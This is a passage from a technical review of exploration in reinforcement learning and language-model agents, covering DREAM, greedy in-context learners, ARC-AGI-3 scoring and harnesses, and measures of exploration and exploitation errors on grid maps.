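This comparison covers only learning to explore. DREAM must also learn the winning sequence for each label, which takes about MA<sup>H</sup> log M trials of random play. Including those trials reduces its advantage to about A<sup>H</sup>, or 64 times, though the advantage still grows fourfold with each additional step. The analysis may also overstate how long RL² takes, because it requires certainty that the agent will never again prefer a worse exploring policy, and in practice RL² might settle on the right one earlier. Either way, RL² is slower mainly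 because it has to get both exploration and exploitation right in the same trial, while DREAM can learn them separately.

### What DREAM found and what it ignored

Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, which all learn to explore and exploit from the same reward. IMPORT also uses the labels during training. The fourth method, PEARL, applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. Its agent guesses which environment it is in and acts as if the guess were right. The researchers didn't train PEARL but calculated the best score it could reach.

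| Test | What the agent should find out | DREAM | Agents trained on one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses, some of them useless | Where the coloured buses go | Best possible score | No better than not exploring |
| Buses with a map | What the map shows | Best possible score | No better than not exploring |
| Kitchen with three fridges | Which ingredient is in each fridge | Close to the best possible score | At best slightly better than not exploring |
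| 3D room seen through a camera | The colour on the sign | Read the sign and solved the task | Close to zero |

In the kitchen, DREAM earned 3.8 times as much reward as E-RL². IMPORT did well there when it had the label but failed without it, so having labels during training does not by itself explain DREAM's success. Each result is an average over only three training runs. The kitchen test gives more evidence about new environments than the 3D room, which had only three versions. DREAM did almost as well on the one kitchen arrangement held out of training as on the other 63.

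PEARL fails because it explores by Thompson sampling, not because it is poorly trained. Thompson sampling can find information only where an informed agent would go to earn reward. An agent that knows where the buses go never needs the map, so no policy that PEARL could imitate would visit it.

The bus test also included grey buses that never led anywhere useful. These had 24 arrangements of their own, so half the information in the label was irrelevant. When Liu and colleagues removed the information penalty, the agent spent its exploring episode on the grey buses and ran out of time for the coloured ones. Exploring both kinds would make sense for an agent that must prepare for any reward, like that of Jin and colleagues, but DREAM only has to prepare for the kinds of goal it met in training. If a later goal required a grey bus, DREAM would have no information about it.

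General-purpose exploration rewards can also direct an agent to the wrong experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a single simple environment where several common rewards do this, including rewards for rarely visited states, prediction errors and information gain. In each case, an agent that maximises the reward learns less than it could about what would have happened under other policies.

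DREAM's labels are easy to provide, but they help only if each training environment comes up repeatedly. In a game that generates a new arrangement for almost every episode, most labels would appear only once, and the exploiting policy would learn nothing from them. DREAM may also be hard to set up. *MAMBA* (2024) reports that DREAM's reward stayed negative in a set of connected rooms where VariBAD and HyperX both scored above 100. DREAM's settings may have been unsuitable for that task.

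### An agent trained only to exploit

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts propose that an agent needs no reward for exploring if three conditions hold. The environment must recur, so that what the agent learns stays useful. The agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit early actions for reward in later episodes.

The greedy agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained to predict the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. It always took the action with the highest predicted value. It was tested on a bandit with three arms and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t. After every episode, the environment changed with probability 1/n, so each one lasted n episodes on average.

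Credit from later episodes shrank by a factor of 0.9 per episode. Since the environment also survives each episode with probability 1 − 1/n, a lasting improvement is worth

Σ<sub>k≥1</sub> [0.9(1 − 1/n)]<sup>k</sup>

times its gain in a single episode. The table gives this figure along with the scores, where 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the environment.

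| Average episodes per environment | Value of a lasting improvement | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The agent lost its advantage when the environment changed after every episode, and also when its memory was too short. Cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens (units of text) to 32 reduced the bandit score from 0.70 to −0.05. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, a cut to 256 was enough to reduce the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

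These tests measure reward, which is an imperfect guide to exploration. An agent without memory also can't exploit what it finds, so we can't tell from its low score how much it explored. Thompson sampling also scored close to zero when the environment changed quickly, although it never stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts recorded where the agent went in one Frozen Lake grid. It visited a range of cells early on and later favoured routes to the goal, but it spent 85% of its steps in just two cells during the first three episodes and 73% after the seventh. In some runs it kept walking into walls or never found the goal.

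Surprisingly, removing credit from later episodes hardly changed the bandit score, though it lowered the Frozen Lake score from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network's predictions vary erratically with the contents of its memory, so that choosing the highest one resembles Thompson sampling. The agent's choices varied widely between repeated runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience, which supports this explanation but does not establish it.

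The agent's training data also came entirely from random actions, so it contained exploration no matter how little the agent itself would have explored. This prevents the collapse seen in the sign test, where the agent stops producing the experience it needs. Random data works well in a bandit with three arms, because a random player often tries an arm and then returns to it. But in Liu and colleagues' lock, random play would produce the right pair of sequences only once in 4,096 trials.

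### When exploring and earning require different actions

The agents that failed in Liu and colleagues' tests met all three of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions. Each environment stayed the same across the exploration and exploitation episodes, the networks had a memory of both, and E-RL² credited early actions for later reward. The conditions are therefore not sufficient, a possibility Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge.

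The results differ because seeking reward also yields the needed information in some tasks but not in others. Pulling a bandit's arm provides both reward and information about that arm, and searching for the goal in Frozen Lake also reveals the layout. But reading a map or a sign gives no reward by itself, and helps only an agent that has already learned to act on it. Even perfect Thompson sampling would not find the map, so the effect that Rentschler and Roberts propose could not replace DREAM's exploration reward in such tasks.

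Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, obtain exploration in another way, by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. Suppose exactly one of two arms pays 1 point, and the agent believes that it is the left arm with probability 0.75. With one try, it should always choose left. With two independent tries, of which only the better counts, choosing left with probability p gives an expected score of

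0.75[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = 0.75. The agent therefore tries the right arm a quarter of the time without any bonus for exploring. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, this objective led to better results than a standard bonus for varied actions. But the tries are independent, so the objective rewards spreading guesses rather than looking up the answer first.

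The effect of an exploration bonus also depends on the agent's memory and on what it already learns from the task reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) varies the bonus, the memory and the task reward. In one test, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent with a good memory can get farther each time. The table shows success rates for two types of network, with and without a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode.

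| Task reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, bonus | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the end | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| The same, with a small penalty for wrong steps | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
| Also for each step of progress along the path | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |

The bonus helped RetNet far more than the GRU, which used little of what it found. A network without memory did worse with the bonus, falling from 6% to almost zero. The penalty of only 1/128 of a point per wrong step stopped every network without a bonus from succeeding. The bonus hurt performance when the task reward already guided the agent along the path.

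Recent results with language models fit the same pattern. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, the share of important places, objects and possible actions that an agent discovers, in three text-based environments. Training a 4-billion-parameter model only to complete tasks reduced its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. This does not contradict Rentschler and Roberts, because each task was a single attempt, with no later episodes in which to use what the agent had found. When Ye and colleagues devoted one training run in six to exploring, with coverage as the reward, task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2%. It reached 79.5% when the agent could explore before receiving its task. Unlike DREAM, this method needs a list of what is worth discovering in each training environment.

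By contrast, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* reports that models learn to explore without a separate exploration reward when training counts success on later attempts. Multiplying the weight of each successive attempt by about 0.6 worked best in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated shop, while 0.9 worked better in Minesweeper. In Sokoban, the model solved 56% of puzzles within three attempts when it kept written reflections on its earlier attempts, but 35% when it kept just the record of its moves.

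An exploration bonus may add little if a model already tries many approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a search agent that, before training, tried 40 to 45 different series of queries per question. Rewarding only correct answers extended the range of questions it could solve more than adding a bonus for finding new combinations of documents. But a computer fault stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison slightly favours the simpler reward.

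## ARC-AGI-3: exploring games with unknown rules

DREAM learned what to look for by practising in environments much like the ones it later faced. Such practice is much less useful in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, because every game has its own rules. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. The best AI model scored about half a percent at launch. By November, the best score was 100%, and the models that did well visited only a tiny share of the states in a typical game.

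### Levels, rules and goals

The foundation describes the games in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five different keys, undo its last move or click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so it can think as long as it likes before each move.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that random moves sometimes solve, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The only sign of success is that the next level begins. Each game is one environment, each playthrough is one episode, and each level is a task. The layout changes from level to level but the rules carry over, so the player has to map each new level but may be able to use a rule learned on level 1 until the end.

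The designers allowed only basic concepts such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They used a program to explore each game's transition graph, and aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 *public* games. The foundation uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 *fully private* for its annual contest. The public games are deliberately easier and share few mechanics with the others, so an agent's score on them is a poor guide to how it would do on the private ones.

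### Why every exploratory move counts

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If a typical successful player completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's credit for that level is

S = (h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. Only moves in the game count as actions. Thinking, taking notes and running code are free.

The baseline h is the median number of actions among players who completed the level. These players were members of the public who played each game once, without having seen it before. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation first used the second-best player, but switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that good reasoning could not match.

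Suppose h is 20 and the solution itself takes 12 moves. If the agent spends x moves on exploring, its credit is

S = (20/(12 + x))².

An agent that makes eight exploratory moves earns 100% credit. With nine it earns 91%, and with 28 it earns 25%. The human players also had to explore, so an agent can earn full credit without knowing the rules in advance, but it has to learn them about as efficiently as the people did.

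Exploring early can still be worthwhile because later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and the last for 5/15. An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions on level 1 because it tests what every object does loses three quarters of that level's credit, or 5% of the game's score. If what it learns lets it finish level 5 in the baseline number of actions instead of 20% more, it gains 31% of that level's credit, or 10% of the game's score.

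To limit the expense of testing, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A solution that slow would earn at most 4% of the level's credit, and ARC Prize considers the cutoff's effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 of 5 also cannot attempt the last three, which carry 80% of the weight.

A score of 100% is well above the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Many testers did not finish every level, and the baseline for each level includes only the testers who finished it. For example, all 10 players solved one public game, but only 2 of 14 solved another.

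### A graph explorer without training

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a preview contest in summer 2025 with six games and 52 levels. It ranked entries by the number of levels they solved and used the number of actions only to break ties, so agents could explore with almost no penalty. An agent could take up to 96,000 actions in each game.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, entered a hand-written explorer that involves no training at all. It works in five stages:

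1. **Dividing the picture.** The program splits each frame into connected patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click. This replaces 4,096 possible clicks with one per patch.
2. **Hiding the status bar.** Each frame includes a counter of the steps left before the level restarts. The program covers it up, since otherwise the same position would look like a new state after every step.
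3. **Ranking the actions.** It sorts the patches into five tiers according to how much their size, shape and colour make them look like buttons or other usable objects.
4. **Storing the graph.** It turns each picture into a short code that identifies the state. For every state, it records which actions it has tried and where they led.
5. **Choosing a move.** If the current state has untried actions in the top tier, it picks one at random. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. When no such state is left within reach, it adds the next tier.

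This is nearest-frontier search with untried actions as the frontier, plus an order of priority. One try per action is enough because the preview games are deterministic.

When the researchers ran the program for the full eight hours, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, 16 in the private games and 14 in the public ones. (Their level-by-level figures show at most 13 solved public levels, so the total may be 29.) In the contest, the program solved only 12 private levels but came third. The submitted version did not mark an action as tried if it reset the level. Whenever such an action was the nearest untried one, the agent took it, returned to the start and headed for the same action again.

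The graph explorer also did better than the language-model agents of the time. The strongest of these, which used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the games, solved five private levels. It took only about 4,000 actions per game because it had to wait for the model on each one. With the same number of actions, random moves solved six levels and the graph explorer solved ten.

The contest's winner, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, solved 18 private levels. It used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on clicks that did nothing. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both it and the runner-up still tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination.

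### Where exhaustive search breaks down

The graph explorer's results vary enormously between games. The step counts below are medians over the runs that solved the level.

| Game | Controls | Levels solved in at least one run | Steps on level 1 | Steps on the slowest solved level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as66 | Arrows and clicks | 9 of 9 | 39 | 3,400 |
| lp85 | Clicks | 8 of 8 | 143 | 17,000 |
| vc33 | Clicks | 8 of 9 | 9 | 69,000 |
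| ft09 | Clicks | 3 of 10 | 125 | 20,000 |
| sp80 | Arrows and clicks | 3 of 8 | 227 | 39,000 |
| ls20 | Arrows | 2 of 8 | 124 | 3,200 |

The number of available actions doesn't explain the differences. The agent has only four actions in ls20, yet it never got past level 2. The player has to give a key the right shape to open an exit. Level 2 adds objects that refill the step counter, and level 3 also requires the key to be the right colour.

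Each of these additions multiplies the number of states. If the player can stand in 100 places and the key has six possible shapes, there are 600 states. Six possible colours raise this to 3,600, and five refills, each either used or still there, raise it to 3,600 × 2⁵ = 115,200. With four actions per state, the explorer would have 460,800 actions to try, almost five times its limit for the whole game. A sixth refill would double that number.

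The explorer has this problem because it treats every state as unrelated to the others. Even if it has crossed a cell a hundred times with a red key, it has to test the same step again with a blue one. The worst-case bounds of Jin and colleagues apply to agents like this, which cannot infer what an untried action does.

Such a search would score almost nothing under the rules of the full benchmark. If a typical player needs 50 actions for a level and the explorer needs 69,000, the explorer would get 0.00005% of the credit, but ARC Prize would have stopped it after 250 actions. The explorer would also fail where the picture shows only part of the state, as on the last level of ls20, because it would merge different states that look the same.

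### From half a percent to 100%

Commercial language models also scored close to zero at first, but for different reasons. The table gives official results on the semi-private games. A *harness* is the software that shows the model each frame, stores its history and passes its moves to the game. The standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

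| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

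The March and July figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the June figure comes from Karten's *Continual Harness* (2026). The standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's year-end results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. For Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2, that score matches the adapter result, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter result too.

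ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A model can fall short on a few levels and still score close to 100% overall, because extra credit on other levels in the same game can make up the difference.

Many other models still score far lower. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% (September) and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

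### What memory settings change

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple puzzle games when it had solved open problems in mathematics. It found two causes in the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its early observations in long games.

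OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used *compaction*, which summarises the history when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game afresh before every move. This increase applies only to the public games, while the 7.78% in the table is for the harder semi-private ones.

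Forgetting a test result hurts an agent's RHAE score, because the agent must either use another action to repeat the test or act on a guess. A person who wrote down only "moved left, nothing happened" would have the same trouble an hour later if they could not remember why they had moved left.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games, which allows a closer comparison. At the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter score, 99.9%, came at a lower effort setting. The standard harness already lets a model take notes, so the 36-point difference comes from what those notes leave out and from how the adapter handles long histories.

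With the standard harness, more thinking also made up for some of the lost memory. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort, and the complete test cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and the cost fell to $26,098, because thinking longer before each move greatly reduced the number of moves. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at medium effort and above.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setting gives the fairer result. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, in its reply to OpenAI, said it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models on equal terms. The foundation also worries that designers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and there is good evidence for this concern. On a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game it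 scored 0% both ways. The Duke team had built the harness around a few other public games.

That evidence is less relevant to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about any game and which OpenAI uses in its own products. A test without them partly measures how well a model can compress its thoughts into notes, which is a different skill from exploring efficiently. Publishing scores with and without the settings, as ARC Prize did for Astra, is more informative than publishing only one.

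### Rules in place of visited states

Memory alone would not have been enough, because in the spring models often failed even when they had seen the information they needed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a pattern in which a model correctly recognised the immediate effect of an action but built a false theory of the game around it, so its later moves tested the wrong things.

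Stronger models wrote better theories of how the games worked. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

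Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes this process explicit. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and has the model do four things:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects, and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. Run the program on everything that has happened so far, and correct it wherever it predicts something that didn't happen.
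4. Search for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, carry it out in the game, and revise the program if something unexpected happens.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar system with two functions. The first, z = encode(grid), reduces the 4,096 cells to the few facts that matter, such as the player's position and the key's colour. The second, z′ = predict(z, action), predicts those facts after the next move. After each turn, the agent compares the prediction with the new frame and uses any mismatch to refine its model. Once it trusts the model, it can search through thousands of imagined moves without taking any action that counts.

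In the ls20 example, the graph explorer had 460,800 actions to try. A program could describe all of them with a few rules: arrows move the player unless a wall is in the way, one symbol changes the key's shape, another changes its colour, a refill works once, and the exit opens when the key matches. An agent might learn these rules by trying each direction and each kind of object once or twice. If it finishes the level in 100 moves, it has covered nearly every rule while visiting at most 101 of the 115,200 states, or less than 0.1%.

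Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games suggest how much such programs help.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last two harnesses differ from the others in more than their world models, so the programs may not account for the whole improvement. When the model scored below 80 on a game with Schema, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. RHAE is meant to penalize every exploratory move, but keeping only the better score leaves out the moves made in the weaker attempt. They applied the same rule when Schema reached 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8, rerunning its weak games with the stronger Claude Fable 5.

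Designers can also study the public games before they build a harness. For that reason, the foundation never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is for the semi-private games and the 100% is for the public ones, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Astra's semi-private results are stronger evidence for rule-writing, because Astra did not need a harness built for the games.

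### Choosing what to test

A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about objects the agent has not visited. If the agent has never touched a yellow tile, for example, the tile could be a door, a trap or decoration, and three programs that differ only on this point would all match the agent's observations. *OPINE-World* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own agent.

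The agent therefore still has to explore, but it can choose moves for which its candidate rules predict different results. eFeX chose its moves on a similar principle, but it had to learn about each action at each node separately. If the agent is considering 1,000 equally likely rules and each test eliminates half of them, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This calculation assumes that the right rule is among the candidates and that the agent can reach a place where a test would distinguish them. If the right rule is missing, the agent may need to see many unexpected results before it comes up with that rule.

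*OPINE-World* argues that most successful ARC-AGI-3 systems have no formal method for choosing informative tests. Its agent represents the rules as a program and uses a probabilistic model to decide what to investigate. The other systems mostly let the language model choose, which seems to have been enough for the strongest models.

Agents with far less computing power now work in a similar way. The 2026 contest runs on the organisers' hardware without internet access, so entrants cannot use the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents test ideas about the rules with short batches of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after older messages drop out of the model's memory.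 The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy or any training on the test games.

Tufa Labs changed its approach most visibly. It had won the preview with a network that learned which clicks would have an effect. ARC Prize describes an entry the team submitted for the 2026 contest's first milestone prize, in which a language model with 27 billion parameters writes code to analyse the game. The team reported that better models and letting them see the game as images improved its results, while hand-made tools made the agent worse. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%.

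## Exploration errors of language-model agents on unknown maps

Every wasted move in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score, whether the agent failed to look for something it needed or failed to use something it had already found. It is hard to tell these errors apart from the moves alone. For example, a robot that turns back down a familiar corridor in a half-explored building could be heading for an unexplored wing, or it could have forgotten that it just came from there.

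Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, classify an agent's moves without guessing its intentions. At each step, they work out which places are worth going to and count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it. In April 2026, they used this measure to compare 13 language models.

### An unknown map with unknown subtasks

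The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with obstacles. In each cell, it learns its coordinates and the directions it can move in. It has to enter a cell to find out whether the cell contains a subtask.

Some subtasks require all of their prerequisites and others only one. An agent that finds a subtask before meeting its prerequisites has to meet them elsewhere and then come back. Finding a subtask reveals the names of those directly before and after it, but not where they are. The only goal is the last subtask, and an episode ends when the agent completes it or has made three times as many moves as the map has open cells. The subtasks have random names such as "9J7T", so a model cannot use general knowledge to guess their order.

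### How the measure classifies a move

A subtask is *pending* if the agent knows the subtask's location and has met its prerequisites. Pending subtasks and the frontier (unvisited cells next to visited ones) determine where the agent should go.

| Situation | Useful destinations | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Frontier cells | Explore |
| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploit |
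| Other subtasks are pending and no frontier is left | Pending subtasks | Exploit |
| Other subtasks are pending and a frontier remains | Pending subtasks and frontier cells | Either |

The measure then applies these rules in order:

1. A move that enters a new cell or completes a pending subtask is progress and never an error.
2. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination.
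3. A move that does bring it closer is fine if there is only one useful destination.
4. If there are several, the move is an error only if it raises the *stale score*.

Without the last rule, an agent between two frontier cells could walk back and forth forever, because every step would bring it closer to one of them. The stale score is

S = c + e + n,

and it starts again from zero after each progress move. The term c counts closed loops, and equals the number of different edges crossed, minus the number of different cells visited, plus 1. The term e counts every crossing of an edge after the second, and n counts every visit to a cell after the second. The allowance of two crossings comes from depth-first search, which never needs more.

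An error counts as an exploration error if the agent should have explored, as an exploitation error if it should have exploited, and as both if either would have been acceptable.

### An example in a corridor

For example, an agent might start in cell 3 of a corridor whose cells are numbered from 1 at the closed left end. Cell 2 contains a key, cell 4 contains a chest that requires the key, and cell 1 contains an exit that requires the chest's contents.

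| Move | Route | Useful destinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 4 | 2, 4 | Progress: finds the locked chest |
| 2–3 | 4 → 3 → 4 | 2, 5 | No error: each step approaches one of them |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | 2, 5 | Exploration error: third crossing of the same edge |
| 5–6 | 3 → 2 → 1 | 2, 5, then 1, 4, 5 | Progress: finds the key, then the exit |
| 7 | 1 → 2 | 4, 5 | No error |
| 8 | 2 → 1 | 4, 5 | Both errors: moves away from both destinations |
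| 9 | 1 → 2 | 4, 5 | Both errors: third crossing |
| 10–11 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 4, 5 | No error, then progress: opens the chest |
| 12 | 4 → 3 | 1 | No error |
| 13 | 3 → 4 | 1 | Exploitation error: moves away from the exit |
| 14–16 | 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 1 | No error: reaches the exit |

Park and colleagues divide each type of error by the number of moves on which it was possible. Exploring was useful on moves 1 to 11, and three of these were exploration errors, a rate of 3/11, or 0.27. Exploiting was possible on moves 6 to 16, and three of these were exploitation errors, so the rate is the same.

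The example also shows two oddities in the scoring. Turning back by mistake counts as two errors at move 8 but only one at move 13, because the stale score does not apply when there is a single destination. Entering a new cell always counts as progress, so an agent gets no penalty for wandering through new cells when it could finish the episode.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) uses a simpler method that judges whole runs, based on the best return the agent could have earned from what it discovered. If the highest possible score is 10, the agent could have earned 7 from its discoveries, and it actually earned 4, then poor exploration lost it 3 points and poor exploitation lost it another 3. The method measures how much each weakness lowered the score but doesn't identify which moves caused the losses.

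### Which errors predicted failure

Park and colleagues generated maps with four, six or eight subtasks. To demand more exploration, they spread the subtasks more thinly and widened the corridors. Maps with eight subtasks had about 80 cells at the lowest density and about 20 at the highest. Each model played 27 episodes with each version of the instructions.

Models with higher exploration error rates failed more often. Across the 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success, while the equivalent figure for exploitation errors was less than 1%. An agent that has found few subtasks has little to exploit, so it can avoid exploitation errors and still fail.

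The correlation probably overstates how much exploration errors cause failure. A failed run continues until the moves run out, so a stuck agent has more time to wander in circles. The error rates also depend on the route each agent happens to take. Park and colleagues treat them as descriptions of behaviour that complement the success rate.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in every episode, so these maps were already too easy in April 2026 to distinguish the best models. Both models are older than those that now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In the second half of an episode, Gemini continued to visit new cells on its way to known destinations, while Claude tended to go straight there, even when a route through new cells was just as short.

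In a separate test on 8 by 8 grids, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, made more exploration errors on maps that demanded more exploration. Its exploitation errors had no clear relationship to the demand for exploitation. Adding subtasks to a grid of the same size increased exploration errors and reduced exploitation errors, perhaps because the agent had to search more of the map but had shorter distances to travel between subtasks.

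### Prompts and added memory

Changing an agent's instructions or memory gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing models. According to the project page for *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise unvisited cells raised its success rate from 63% to 80% and reduced its exploration error rate by about a fifth.

Adding a memory summary helped even more. After every move, a simple program listed the visited cells, the frontier, the known obstacles, and the subtasks that were complete or ready, all of which was information already in the model's history.

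| Model | Memory summary | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

Most of the exploration errors therefore came from losing track of the map, not from a tendency to avoid exploring. The measure identifies what the agent should have done, but not why it failed. Choosing where to go next is easy once the agent knows where the frontier is. An agent that always walked to the nearest frontier cell would make no exploration errors, and it would have been a useful baseline.

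Meaningful names had mixed effects. When Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate on four hand-made maps rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. Gemini made far fewer exploitation errors but a third more exploration errors, possibly because it relied on prior knowledge of cooking instead of searching the map.

Newer models also benefit from an explicit map. In *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026), agents move around an image and see only part of it at a time. When a grid map replaced text notes, the share of Gemini 3.6 Flash's moves that revisited places it had already seen fell from 16.3% to 6.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra's coverage rose from 71.0% to 81.3% with a grid map instead of its full visual history. On a harder level, though, 46.1% of Terra's moves were revisits even with the map. Claude Fable 5 searched most thoroughly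 on both levels and made few revisits, but its coverage was slightly higher with text notes than with the map.

### Training over several attempts

A memory summary helps a model keep track of one attempt. Training can also teach it to use early attempts to prepare for later ones. Lin and colleagues tried this by rewarding a model for its total successes over three attempts.

This reward encourages a model to give up an early success only if it gains enough later. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt without exploring, and with probability q on the last two after using the first only to explore, exploring pays when

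2q > 3p, which means q > 1.5p.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time gains from giving up its first attempt to explore only if its success rate then rises above 30%. A model that already succeeds more than two thirds of the time cannot gain this way. Rewarding the total across attempts can therefore discourage exploration here too, as it did in Norman and Clune's tests. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward the final episode instead, so exploring increases the reward whenever it makes success in that episode more likely. They designed their method for environments with several agents, where the model must also adapt its strategy to the others.

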